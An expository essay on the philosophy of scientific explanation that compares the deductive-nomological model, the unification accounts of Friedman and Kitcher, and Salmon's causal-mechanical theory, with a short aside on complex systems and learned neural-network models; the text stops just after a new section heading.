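# Unification and Causal Mechanism as Accounts of Scientific Understanding, and What They Imply for Complex Systems

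## What a theory of scientific explanation has to account for

Philosophers of science ask what an explanation of why something happens adds to an accurate report that it happens. Two answers have had most of the attention since the 1970s. Unificationists hold that explaining means deriving many different phenomena from few assumptions or with few patterns of reasoning. Causal and mechanical theorists hold that it means showing which causes produce a phenomenon, often by showing which parts and activities produce it and how they fit together. Both camps were reacting to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). That model fails in a handful of simple cases that philosophers still use to test its successors.

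A description can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' markings accurately without explaining why the species developed them. Theories of scientific explanation deal with why things happen, whether the thing is a single event, like the extinction of the dinosaurs, or a repeating pattern. They do not cover other uses of the word "explain", such as explaining how to bake a pie or what a word means.

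Explanation also differs from understanding. An explanation is a set of statements, which can be correct even if nobody reads them. Understanding is something a person achieves, and someone can have a good explanation without achieving it, or feel sure they understand when they don't. Hempel and Oppenheim worried particularly about this false feeling, and borrowed an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel in which a town has been heavily bombed for a long time. People find it easy to understand when told that morale there collapsed, and just as easy when told that the inhabitants grew defiant. Since the feeling would have come with either outcome, it is poor evidence that anybody has grasped why one of them occurred. A good explanation also doesn't have to feel familiar, since a falling stone is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains its fall.

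Hempel and Oppenheim hold that the kind of understanding that matters to science consists in seeing a phenomenon as a special case of a general regularity. This definition excludes feelings, but it also largely leaves out the person who understands. A student can recite a derivation with no idea what would follow if a premise were different, and most teachers would hesitate to say that the student understands.

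### The deductive-nomological model

"Deductive-nomological" means "by deduction from laws" (*nomos* is Greek for law). The *explanandum* is the sentence describing what needs explaining, and the *explanans* is the set of sentences offered to explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them. The explanans must also have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test it at least in principle. Finally, every sentence in the explanans must be true.

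Their first illustration is a mercury thermometer in hot water. The column does something slightly odd: it dips before it climbs. Set out as a derivation, the explanation runs like this:

- Law: glass and mercury expand when they warm, and mercury expands considerably more.
- Law: glass conducts heat slowly.
- Condition: the thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in part of it.
- Condition: somebody plunges it into hot water.
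- Conclusion: the mercury column drops for a moment and then rises swiftly.

The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass and rises. Anyone who knew the laws and the conditions beforehand would have expected this. Salmon later called this idea "nomic expectability", and it is central to the model. It also led Hempel and Oppenheim to the bold claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the reasoner already knows that the event has happened.

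Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to be true, even though scientists only ever have evidence. If strong evidence were enough, an account that fitted all the data of its day, but that later data overturned, would once have been a correct explanation and then stopped being one. They found it more natural to say that it was never correct, though people once had good reason to think it was.

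The model covers explanations of both events and regularities. Explaining an event, which happens at a particular time and place, means deriving it from laws and conditions. An example is an oar looking bent in the water this morning. Explaining a regularity means deriving a general pattern from something more general. For example, the wave theory of light explains the law of refraction, and Newton's laws, together with the mass and radius of the earth, explain Galileo's law of falling bodies.

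All of this depends heavily on the word "law", which turned out to be very hard to define. Wesley Salmon's history of the early debate, *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares the statement that no sphere of enriched uranium has a mass above 100,000 kilograms with the same statement about gold. Even if both are true, only the uranium statement looks like a law, because the uranium would reach critical mass long before the sphere grew that large. The gold statement looks like an accident, because someone rich enough could make such a sphere. Yet both statements meet Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria for a law, since both are universal in form and neither needs to mention any particular object.

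It seems circular to distinguish laws from accidents by saying that only laws support claims about what would happen if things were otherwise, because we would already need to know which generalizations are laws to know which ones support such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no account of laws is generally accepted, and the lack of one is greatest in sciences such as biology and economics. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of the two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a sperm or egg cell. Biologists constantly use this law in explanations, although it has known exceptions.

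### Derivations that do not explain

The problem with laws might have been a minor unresolved detail. The next two cases are more serious, because the laws seem acceptable and the logic is valid, yet the result is clearly not an explanation.

The flagpole example comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A vertical pole of height *h* stands on level ground, and the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top form a right-angled triangle, and the shadow's length is *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and this deduction is a good explanation of the shadow. The equation can also be rearranged as *h* = *s* tan *θ*, so the pole's height can be deduced from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law. This second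 deduction also meets all four conditions, but hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon gives the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. His other cases also point to causation. Even if a storm followed every sharp fall in a barometer's reading, the fall would be an excellent basis for predicting the storm but would not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. This counts against the claim that explanation and prediction share a form. Similarly, sailors before Newton knew how high and low water varied with the position and phase of the moon, so they could have derived the tides from the moon, but they had no idea why the two were connected.

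If the model required the conditions to come before the event, it would exclude one of Salmon's cases, the derivation of a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon after the eclipse. It would not exclude the barometer case, because the barometer falls before the storm arrives. Hempel considered a requirement of this kind and declined to adopt it.

The second case is an argument from Salmon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full: All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a male who regularly takes birth control pills. Therefore, John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound and runs in the right direction, but it doesn't explain the outcome, because the pills have nothing to do with it.

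Hempel and Oppenheim did demand that a derivation need its law, which might seem to rule this out. It doesn't. Strike out the generalization about males on the pill and the argument collapses, so the derivation does need it. The irrelevant factor is inside the law, where a check on the logic cannot find it. Salmon's first remedy was to compare probabilities:

P(pregnancy | male and takes the pill) = P(pregnancy | male) = 0

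Among men, taking the pill makes no difference to the chance of pregnancy, so it doesn't explain why Jones isn't pregnant. As Salmon put it, irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A defender of the model could reply that the generalization about men and pills isn't a real law, but would need a principled reason for saying so, which returns us to the problem raised by the gold sphere.

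Hempel was unwilling to add a requirement that explanations cite causes, because he thought the notion of cause needed analysis at least as much as the notion of explanation. Like most early defenders of the model, he analysed causation in terms of regularities, so saying that one thing caused another implies that a law connects things of those kinds. But regularities also connect shadows with flagpoles, and men taking the pill with the absence of pregnancy. These two cases therefore count against the regularity view of causation as well, or at least show that it is incomplete.

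### The footnote about laws

A third failure is less well known outside philosophy and arguably deeper. Hempel and Oppenheim found it themselves and reported it in a footnote, which Salmon cites as note 33 (note 28 in the original journal).

Kepler's laws of planetary motion (K) follow in a single step from the statement "K and B", where B is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. "K and B" is general and well supported, but it is worthless as an explanation of why planets move as they do, because K is derived from itself and B plays no part. Any law can be derived in this way from its conjunction with another. Yet the derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, which everybody accepts as a real explanation, also deduces a weaker statement from a stronger one. Hempel and Oppenheim said that they could not explain what makes Newton's laws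 more comprehensive than Kepler's in a way that "K and B" is not, and they restricted their formal definition to explanations of single events.

Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed and blocked a similar trick in explanations of single events. Suppose somebody wants to explain the snow on Mount Everest using the law that all metals conduct heat well. They could add the sentence "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal, then Everest is snowcapped." In formal logic an if-then sentence is true whenever its second half is true, so this one is true. Together with the law about metals, it implies that Everest is snowcapped. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore required that it be possible to verify the added sentence without first verifying that Everest is snowcapped. In 1961 three logicians, Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague, found a way around that condition too.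 Kaplan published a repair the same year, and Jaegwon Kim offered another in 1963. Salmon treats the whole episode as technical tinkering, which seems fair. Nobody found such a simple repair for the problem in the footnote.

### Two grand traditions

Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, looked back on the debate as a contest between "two grand traditions". In Hempel's tradition, to explain something is to bring it under laws. The most persuasive examples are theoretical derivations, such as that of the laws of optics from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Salmon found this ironic because these derivations explain laws, which is the kind of explanation the footnote had set aside.

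Michael Scriven was the main advocate of the other tradition, in which explaining an event means identifying its cause. In his best-known example, somebody's knee hits a desk and an inkwell tips over, and the knock explains the spill without any mention of a law. Hempel replied that the word "caused" implies a law linking such knocks to such spills, and that without one there would be only a story in which one thing happened after another. According to Salmon, Scriven held that a law may justify an explanation if it is challenged, but that the explanation is complete without the law. This tradition works best for particular events, such as the sinking of the Titanic. It is less clear what it would mean to cite the cause of a law of nature. The tradition's advocates also had no good account of what causation is, and David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that experience never reveals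 a connection between cause and effect, only that one regularly follows the other.

Each modern account starts from the weak point of one tradition. In 1974, Michael Friedman addressed the problem in the footnote by proposing that science increases understanding when it reduces the number of independent assumptions people have to accept. Newton's laws replace many separate assumptions, whereas "K and B" is still two assumptions joined by an "and". Philip Kitcher later reformulated the idea in terms of patterns of argument, and claimed that it could also handle the flagpole case without presupposing causes. Both accounts keep derivation as part of explanation and add a further condition.

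Salmon instead tried to define causal processes and interactions in physical terms that would survive Hume's criticism, and he came to think of an explanation as showing the mechanisms that underlie the phenomena. A theory of this kind handles the flagpole and the pills easily, provided it includes an account of what causation is. It also fits a common feeling, which Hempel and Oppenheim had themselves noted, that only a theory of a thing's micro-structure brings real understanding, because only such a theory reveals the inner mechanism.

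### Complex systems and learned models

The disagreement has practical consequences for complex systems. The term has no agreed definition, but a complex system has many parts, whose interactions matter so much that we can learn little about how the whole will behave from facts about each part on its own. What counts as a part is also open to choice. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss one complex system, the cotton market, without using the name. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator in New Orleans who began to sell, and to smaller ones who panicked and followed. Hempel and Oppenheim judged this explanation incomplete because it relied on regularities of supply and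 demand, and of how people protect their money, that nobody could state precisely.

The newspapers' account left out nearly everything about the individual traders. This is *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail without saying anything false. *Idealization* means deliberately assuming something false about the system. For example, a biologist may treat a population as infinite so that chance fluctuations disappear from the equations. A strict reading of Hempel and Oppenheim's truth requirement would disqualify any explanation that contains such an assumption, and theories of idealization differ in how they respond to this problem.

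An *intervention* is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't cause a storm. Sawing two metres off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height.

A *learned model* is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose numerical settings, the *weights*, come from *training* on data. Training usually begins with random weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and record every activation, but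 none of these numbers is labeled. No engineer chose any single weight for a purpose, and what one weight contributes depends on a great many others. A patient person could work out the output for any input by hand. They would have deduced it from true premises and predicted it correctly, which comes close to what Hempel and Oppenheim asked of an explanation, but they might still have no idea why the network gave that answer.

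## Understanding as unification: Friedman and Kitcher

Hempel and Oppenheim could not say why deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's explains them, while deriving them from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law doesn't. Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that Newton's laws explain because they reduce the number of independent phenomena that people have to take as given, which the conjunction doesn't do.

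By phenomena Friedman means regularities, not single events. His main illustration is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a huge number of tiny molecules moving according to Newton's mechanics. If a container of volume *V* holds *N* molecules of mass *m*, whose squared speed is on average *v*², mechanics gives the pressure *p*:

*pV* = ⅓ *N m v*²

In the kinetic theory, the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to the total kinetic energy of its molecules, and its temperature is proportional to their average kinetic energy, ½*mv*². Halving the volume at a fixed temperature therefore doubles the pressure, which is Boyle's law. Two gases at the same temperature have the same average kinetic energy, so the lighter molecules must move faster. An oxygen molecule has about sixteen times the mass of a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen molecules move about four times as fast. This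 explains Graham's law, which says that light gases escape through a small hole faster than heavy ones. Physicists had accepted the two laws as unrelated facts. With the kinetic theory they could derive both, using the mechanics they already needed for planets and pendulums.

Friedman answers the old complaint that science only exchanges one mystery for another by arguing that an explanation replaces several mysteries with one. Nineteenth-century physicists could derive Boyle's law from the assumption that molecules obey Newton's laws, but nobody could say why molecules obey them. On Friedman's account, the derivation still explains Boyle's law because the same assumption also accounts for other things that were unexplained. Whether a derivation explains anything therefore depends on how it changes the whole body of knowledge, and nobody can tell by inspecting the derivation alone.

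### Counting independent facts

Friedman counts facts in *K-atomic statements*, where *K* is the set of laws that a scientific community accepts at a given time. He can't count sentences, because "and" can join any two of them into one. One statement is acceptable independently of another if people could have enough evidence for it without thereby having enough evidence for the other. A statement is K-atomic if it is not equivalent to two or more independently acceptable generalizations taken together. The conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law is not K-atomic, because observing planets doesn't support Boyle's law and compressing gases doesn't support Kepler's laws.

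Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, goes through the formal definitions that Friedman builds on this unit. The K-cardinality of a set of laws Δ, written K-card(Δ), is the smallest number of K-atomic statements that are together equivalent to the set. A law *S* reduces the set if adding *S* lowers the number:

K-card(Δ ∪ {*S*}) < K-card(Δ)

Adding *S* to a set can lower the number of atomic statements the set amounts to. If *S* implies everything in the set, then *S* alone is equivalent to the enlarged set, so one atomic statement replaces many. Roughly, a law explains its consequences if it reduces them in this way. The conjunction of Kepler's and Boyle's laws reduces nothing, because its consequences amount to two atomic statements with or without it.

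This would have solved the problem in Hempel and Oppenheim's footnote if there were any K-atomic statements. Salmon argues that there probably aren't, at least among statements that could be fundamental laws. He divides Newton's law of gravitation into three parts. The first covers pairs of bodies that are both of astronomical size, and the motions of the planets and the moon support it. The second covers pairs with one astronomical body and one smaller one, and every falling apple supports it. The third covers pairs of smaller bodies, and Henry Cavendish's torsion-balance experiment, which detected the attraction between lead balls, supports it. Together the three parts are equivalent to the original law, and each has its own evidence. So the law that was supposed to replace many facts with one already counts as three. The parts can also be divided further, for example by separating the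 smaller bodies into those above and below one kilogram. If every general statement can be divided like this, there are no K-atomic statements to count.

The division is surely artificial, because nobody thinks that nature has a boundary at "astronomical size". But Friedman can't exclude it on that ground without adding an account of which classifications are natural and which are contrived, since his definition uses only evidence and logical equivalence. Philip Kitcher, who published a criticism of Friedman in 1976 and then tried to rescue the idea, ended up needing such an account too.

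### From statements to patterns

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher counts patterns of reasoning instead of statements. An astronomer who has derived the orbit of Mars can derive the orbit of Venus by the same steps with different numbers. The two derivations need different premises about masses and positions, so what they have in common shows up in a count of patterns but not in a count of premises.

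For Kitcher, an ideal explanation is a derivation, a sequence of lines in which each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Different derivations can share an *argument pattern*, which consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. A *schematic argument* is a sequence of *schematic sentences*, in which dummy letters replace some of the words. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*". (An allele is a version of a gene, and a homozygous organism has two copies of the same one.) The *filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter. In this example, *A* is replaced by the name of an allele and *P* by the name of a trait. The *classification* states which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

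Argument patterns vary in *stringency*, which is how hard they are to satisfy. Every argument fits a pattern in which any expression can be replaced by any other, while only one argument fits a pattern with no placeholder letters left to fill in. Logicians study patterns that fix an argument's form but not its subject matter, whereas a pattern from genetics also requires the argument to be about alleles and traits.

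Kitcher now lets *K* stand for all the statements a community accepts, not only the laws. He assumes that they are consistent and include all their own logical consequences. A *systematization* of *K* is any set of arguments that derives some members of *K* from others, and it is acceptable if every step is valid and every premise belongs to *K*. A *generating set* is a set of patterns such that every derivation in the systematization fits one of them. Kitcher also requires completeness, which means that anyone who uses a pattern must accept every acceptable derivation that fits it. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars, for example, must also accept the same explanation for Venus. The *conclusion set* contains the conclusions of all the derivations. The *explanatory store*, E(*K*), is the systematization that unifies *K* best, and a derivation explains its conclusion, for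 that community, only if it belongs to the store.

In Kitcher's account, unifying power rises with the number of conclusions and the stringency of the patterns, and falls with the number of patterns. He gives no formula for trading these off, which matters because more stringent patterns usually yield fewer conclusions. He hopes that whenever two systematizations have different strengths, a third combines them, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is true. He also allows that for some bodies of belief there may be no fact about which systematization is best.

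Patterns also help explain how a student can recite a derivation without understanding it, a problem that Hempel and Oppenheim's definition left unsolved. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had pointed out that students often know a theory's equations but still can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter. According to Kitcher, these students have learned the statements but have not absorbed the patterns.

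### Crossing two hybrids

Kitcher's best examples come from genetics, where he reconstructs the pattern behind Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance. Peas can be round or wrinkled. Filled in for a cross between two hybrid plants, the pattern gives this derivation:

1. Premise: there are two alleles, *A* and *a*, and *A* is dominant.
2. Premise: peas with *AA* or *Aa* are round, and peas with *aa* are wrinkled.
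3. Premise: both parents are *Aa*.
4. Premise: a parent passes on either one of its two alleles with probability ½.
5. From 3 and 4: the expected proportions among the offspring are ¼ *AA*, ½ *Aa* and ¼ *aa*.
6. From 2 and 5: the expected proportions are ¾ round and ¼ wrinkled.

Line 5 is simple arithmetic. The chance of getting *A* from both parents is ½ × ½ = ¼, and so is the chance of getting *a* from both. A mixed pair can arise in two ways, each with a chance of ¼. If one parent is *aa* instead, the same steps give half round peas and half wrinkled ones. If the trait is height, they give proportions of tall and short plants. Only line 4 has the same wording in every instance.

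Geneticists then discovered cases that the pattern could not handle. Some traits depend on several genes, and some genes tend to be inherited together because they are on the same chromosome. In meiotic drive, an allele gets into more than half of a parent's sperm or eggs, which makes line 4 false. Geneticists revised the pattern, and for meiotic drive they replaced the fixed ½ with a variable. If both parents pass on *A* with probability *q*, the expected share of *aa* offspring is (1 − *q*)², which is a quarter when *q* is 0.5 but only one in a hundred when *q* is 0.9. Hardly any universal law about the transmission of genes was left, yet geneticists were still reasoning in recognizably the same way. Kitcher concludes that a science may be general because of its patterns, even if it has no grand laws. This is an advance for anyone who worries that biology has too few laws to satisfy the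 deductive-nomological model.

Molecular biologists later also extended the pattern by trying to derive line 2, which Mendel had to take as a premise, from the sequence of the DNA and the chemistry of the cell. Kitcher calls this *explanation extension*. In several cases they could derive an organism's protein chains from its DNA, but when Kitcher wrote they knew too little about cells and embryos to complete the derivation of a visible trait. Sickle-cell anemia was among the cases where they had come closest.

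None of these definitions mentions causes, so they apply equally well in mathematics, where there are none. By the eighteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for solving polynomial equations up to the fourth degree, but the formulas relied on separate tricks, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought the tricks did not show why such formulas exist. Évariste Galois later found a single criterion for when an equation has a solution of this kind, which covers the four old cases and all others. Galois seems to have explained something, and it would be hard to say what if all explanations had to cite causes. Kitcher goes much further and holds that causal order itself derives from explanatory order, but his definition of unification can be judged without that claim.

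### Hexed salt

The lack of a formula for trade-offs doesn't matter when one systematization is better on every count. Kitcher uses a familiar example in which a magician casts a spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, but the spell doesn't explain why, just as John Jones's birth control pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

To extend the example, suppose that ten samples of table salt have dissolved in water, and that a magician had hexed four of them and a priest had blessed three others. One systematization uses a single pattern: *X* is table salt, *X* was put in water, all table salt put in water dissolves, so *X* dissolved. Its filling instruction is to replace *X* with the name of a sample of some substance. A rival systematization has two patterns of the same form, one about hexed table salt and one about blessed table salt, and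 lets the name of any physical object replace *X*. The single pattern yields ten conclusions, while the two rival patterns yield seven. It is also more stringent, because the rival patterns allow every name it allows and others too. The first systematization is therefore better on all three criteria (number of patterns, number of conclusions and stringency), so there is no need to weigh them against each other. In practice, chemists would derive the generalization about salt from facts about molecules and bonds, using a pattern that also covers many other substances.

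A defender of magic could add the ordinary pattern to the magical ones, which would restore the missing conclusions but increase the number of patterns. The defender could instead disguise two patterns as one by inventing a predicate such as "is either hexed, or unhexed and composed of sodium chloride". Kitcher rules this out by requiring the predicates in a pattern to be *projectable*, which means that observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Seeing hexed salt dissolve and unhexed sodium chloride dissolve doesn't support a generalization about the invented category. Friedman would have needed the same appeal to natural classifications against Salmon's division of gravity. Kitcher makes this appeal openly, but he takes the community's judgments about projectability as given and doesn't derive them from unification.

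A subtler version uses the generalization "All hexable salt dissolves." All salt could be hexed, even if most of it never is, so it covers every sample and loses no conclusions. Here Kitcher appeals to a further principle, that we should drop unnecessary clauses. This principle seems sensible, but it isn't one of his three criteria.

On Kitcher's account, greater unity is a reason to adopt a new theory only when nobody has a strong argument against the theory on other grounds. For example, in the 1920s and 1930s, supporters of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift could show that it would connect many facts about rocks, fossils and ancient climates. Most geologists still rejected the theory because they thought they had a compelling argument that continents cannot move.

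### Everything explains itself

Kitcher argues that the pattern "α, therefore α", where any accepted statement may replace α, unifies little or nothing because it has no stringency, meaning that it places no restriction on what can go in. Otherwise it would seem to be the most unified pattern of all, since every member of *K* is a conclusion of this single pattern.

*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) describes a better trick that this answer does not rule out. We can collect all the conclusions of Mendel's pattern and replace it with the pattern "α, therefore α", with the instruction that only those conclusions may replace α. The new pattern yields exactly the same conclusions as Mendel's, and its instructions are no more permissive. If we replace every pattern in the explanatory store this way, the number of patterns and the conclusions stay the same, but every fact now explains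 itself.

Kitcher anticipated this problem in a 1981 paper and added a requirement. Suppose we relax a pattern's filling instructions so that any expression of the same grammatical type can replace each letter. If we could then use the pattern to derive any sentence at all, its unification is spurious. The pattern "α, therefore α" fails this test, however strictly its original instructions limit what can replace α.

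Gijsbers argues that the requirement rules out too much and too little. It excludes the pattern "α; if α then β; therefore β", since that also ends in a bare letter. Yet someone who asks why a rose is red may learn something from the answer that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. Whether this is much of an explanation is open to doubt, but the other half of the argument doesn't depend on it. Consider a pattern in the store whose conclusions all have the form "α is bigger than the moon". Replace it with this one:

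α is bigger than the moon. Therefore, α is bigger than the moon.

The instruction is to pick only objects for which the old pattern yielded that conclusion. However far we relax this instruction, the pattern will only produce sentences of the form "X is bigger than the moon", so it passes Kitcher's test. Yet it still uses a fact to explain itself. The same trick works for any pattern whose conclusions have some fixed wording, including Mendel's.

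Kitcher's later ban on contrived predicates doesn't help. "Is something for which the old pattern yielded a conclusion" is hardly projectable, but the instruction doesn't need that predicate. It could simply require the name of an astronomical body, because a derivation is acceptable only if its premise already belongs to *K*, which excludes the false cases. A more technical defense is that Kitcher defines relative stringency only for patterns with the same steps and for pairs in which one pattern spells out steps that the other leaves open. A one-step repetition and a six-line derivation from genetics fit neither description, so his definitions don't imply that the two are equally stringent. This is true but helps him little, because he needs the repetition to rank as less stringent, and this defense leaves the two patterns unranked.

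Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert offered a more promising answer in 1994, which Gijsbers accepts as a solution to this particular problem. They divide what a community knows into basic statements and statements that it can derive from the basic ones. Unification increases when an observation moves from the basic part to the derived part. It decreases when a hypothesis is added to the basic part, and complex hypotheses decrease it more than simple ones. Adding a hypothesis that accounts for just one observation lowers unification overall, and deriving a statement from itself doesn't change it. Schurz and Lambert first break knowledge down into its logically relevant elements so that people can't inflate the count with conjunctions. The result is close to what Friedman wanted, but without his K-atomic statements.

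Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, describes another way to get bad patterns into the explanatory store. Roland puts "God willed that" in front of every premise of every pattern and adds the premise "Whatever God wills obtains". All the old conclusions still follow, the number of patterns is the same, and each is exactly as easy to fill in as before. By Kitcher's criteria, biology with these additions is therefore at least as good as ordinary biology, and arguably better, since its patterns resemble one another more. Kitcher's strict definition would block this for a community that doesn't already accept the premises about God. But Kitcher calls that restriction an idealization, because scientists often accept new premises for the sake of the explanations they permit.

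The obvious response is that God contributes nothing to these derivations, so the principle about idle clauses should remove him. Roland replies that in Kitcher's system, whether a clause is idle depends on which patterns people have already accepted, so the response assumes that they have accepted ordinary biology's patterns over the pious ones. This reply is fair against Kitcher's official criteria, but it would be weaker against someone who counted words, since each pious pattern is longer than the original and yields nothing extra.

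### The runner-up explains nothing

James Woodward, who developed an influential theory of causal explanation in terms of interventions, objects that on Kitcher's account only derivations in the best systematization explain. A derivation that belongs only to the second-best one explains nothing, rather than explaining less well, even if the two systematizations are almost equally good. Kitcher allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate which systematization is best, so it may also be indeterminate whether a particular derivation explains anything.

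Kitcher can soften this because he defines the store relative to what a community believes. Physicists before James Clerk Maxwell could therefore have acceptable explanations of how light behaves and, separately, of how electric charges attract. Maxwell's theory later absorbed their patterns into larger ones that preserved the old derivations. Similarly, nineteenth-century chemists used the formulas of compounds and the weights of atoms to explain the proportions by weight in which elements combine. Their successors extended these derivations by using the arrangement of electrons in atoms to explain the formulas themselves.

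Kitcher acknowledges that scientists still use other explanations whose premises they no longer fully accept, such as Newtonian explanations of trajectories and Mendelian explanations of crosses. His definition of a *correct* explanation creates a further problem, because it counts only derivations that would be in the store at the ideal limit of scientific inquiry. If the patterns in that store differ enough from today's, nobody has yet explained anything, which is hard to believe. A person who can derive the tides from Newton's theory of gravity understands them better than a sailor with a tide table, even if a physicist who knows general relativity understands gravity better still. An account of understanding should allow for such degrees, but Kitcher's definition of the store does not.

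### Understanding as compression

The definition also leaves out the person who understands. Shaffer objects that a small set of assumptions may be as unintelligible as the facts it replaces, or more so. String theory, which aims to derive both general relativity and quantum mechanics from one set of principles, has fewer basic assumptions than the two theories together but much harder mathematics. Shaffer also points out that no realistic amount of computing power would let anyone compare all possible systematizations of everything science accepts, or even check that they are consistent. This second objection is less serious than it seems, because Kitcher only asks scientists to choose between systematizations that somebody has proposed. The objection about intelligibility is more damaging, since having fewer patterns doesn't help a person who can't use them.

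Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) keeps the idea that understanding means deriving many results from little information, but applies it to how a person represents that information. He proposes that people understand something to the extent that they have compressed information about it into a compact representation and can use this representation to generate the information they need. For example, two students might learn the results of crossing peas for seven traits, each with two alleles. Each trait has three possible genotypes and so six different pairings of parents, which makes forty-two crosses in all. One student memorizes the forty-two results. The other remembers which allele is dominant for each trait and how to work through Mendel's pattern, and can work out all the results from these. If an eighth trait is added, the first student has to memorize six more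 results, while the second only has to learn which of the new alleles is dominant.

Measuring the length of what a person has to store deals with several of the difficulties. Salmon's division of the law of gravitation into three is not a problem, because three laws take longer to write down than one. The pattern "α, therefore α" saves no length, because whoever uses it has to store every conclusion as a premise. The constant references to God make every pattern longer. A theory that comes second can still compress a great deal and so provide understanding, though less of it. A person who owns a textbook on string theory but can't derive anything from it has gained no understanding, however few principles the book contains.

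Contrived predicates are harder to get rid of, because length depends on the language. In a language with a single short word for "hexed, or unhexed and composed of sodium chloride", the magician's pattern is as compact as the chemist's. Information theorists have proved that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of any data by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language matters little for very large bodies of data. But when two short explanations are compared, the fixed amount may be bigger than the difference between them. Someone therefore still has to say which vocabulary is right, as Friedman and Kitcher did.

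Compression also doesn't solve the flagpole problem. Someone who remembers the pole's height and someone who remembers the shadow's length each store one number, along with the sun's angle and the same law, and each can calculate the other's number.

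## Understanding as knowledge of causal mechanisms: from Salmon to the new mechanists

The causal answer to the flagpole problem needs a sound account of causation. Salmon's first account, from 1971, used only probabilities. It failed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. For example, low barometer readings and storms go together, but among days with the same air pressure, the reading doesn't help predict a storm. The same would be true if a falling reading lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm.

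By the time Salmon published *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), he had concluded that something physical must connect a cause to its effect. He then had to say what the connection is without appealing to the hidden powers that Hume had ruled out.

### Marks, processes and interactions

Salmon took a clue from special relativity. As Hitchcock (1995) explains in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, the theory's rule that nothing can travel faster than light applies only to some kinds of thing. If a laser turned once a second at the centre of a circular wall 100,000 kilometres away, its spot of light would move around the wall at about 628,000 kilometres a second, roughly twice the speed of light. This would break no law of physics, because the spot can't carry anything from one part of the wall to another. If someone held a dark filter in front of one small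 patch of the wall, the spot would dim there and return to full brightness as soon as it moved on.

Salmon calls the moving spot a *pseudo-process* and contrasts it with *causal processes*, which can carry an influence from place to place. The laser beam is a causal process, and so is a baseball in flight. His test is whether a process can transmit a *mark*, which requires three things:

- Left alone, the process would have kept some characteristic *Q* all the way from point A to point B.
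- A single local interaction at A changes *Q* into *Q*′.
- The process then has *Q*′ at B and at every stage in between, with no further intervention.

A baseball meets the criterion because a scuff made by sandpaper stays on the ball. An unscuffed ball also meets it, since it would have kept a scuff if it had received one. The first condition rules out coincidences. If someone covered the laser with a filter just as someone else held one up at the wall, the spot would stay dim all the way round, but it would have done so even without the filter at the wall.

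Two processes have a *causal interaction* if they meet and each undergoes a lasting change that it wouldn't have undergone otherwise. A collision that dents both cars is a causal interaction. When two beams of light cross, they distort each other where they meet, but each then continues as before, so they don't interact causally.

For Salmon, explaining an event means showing how it fits into this network of processes and interactions. He distinguishes two aspects of explanation, which can be illustrated with a breaking window. The *etiological* aspect traces what led to the event, such as a bat striking a ball that flew across a garden and hit the window. The *constitutive* aspect describes what the event consists of, such as cracks spreading through the glass as the bonds between its atoms break.

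In the flagpole case, light that just misses the top of the pole travels on to the ground, so a causal process connects the pole to the edge of its shadow. But the mark test doesn't give this process a direction, so it can't establish whether the pole or the shadow is the cause. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, writes that he never meant the test to do this, and that the difference between cause and effect needs separate treatment, for example in terms of increasing entropy.

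### The shadow of a scratched car

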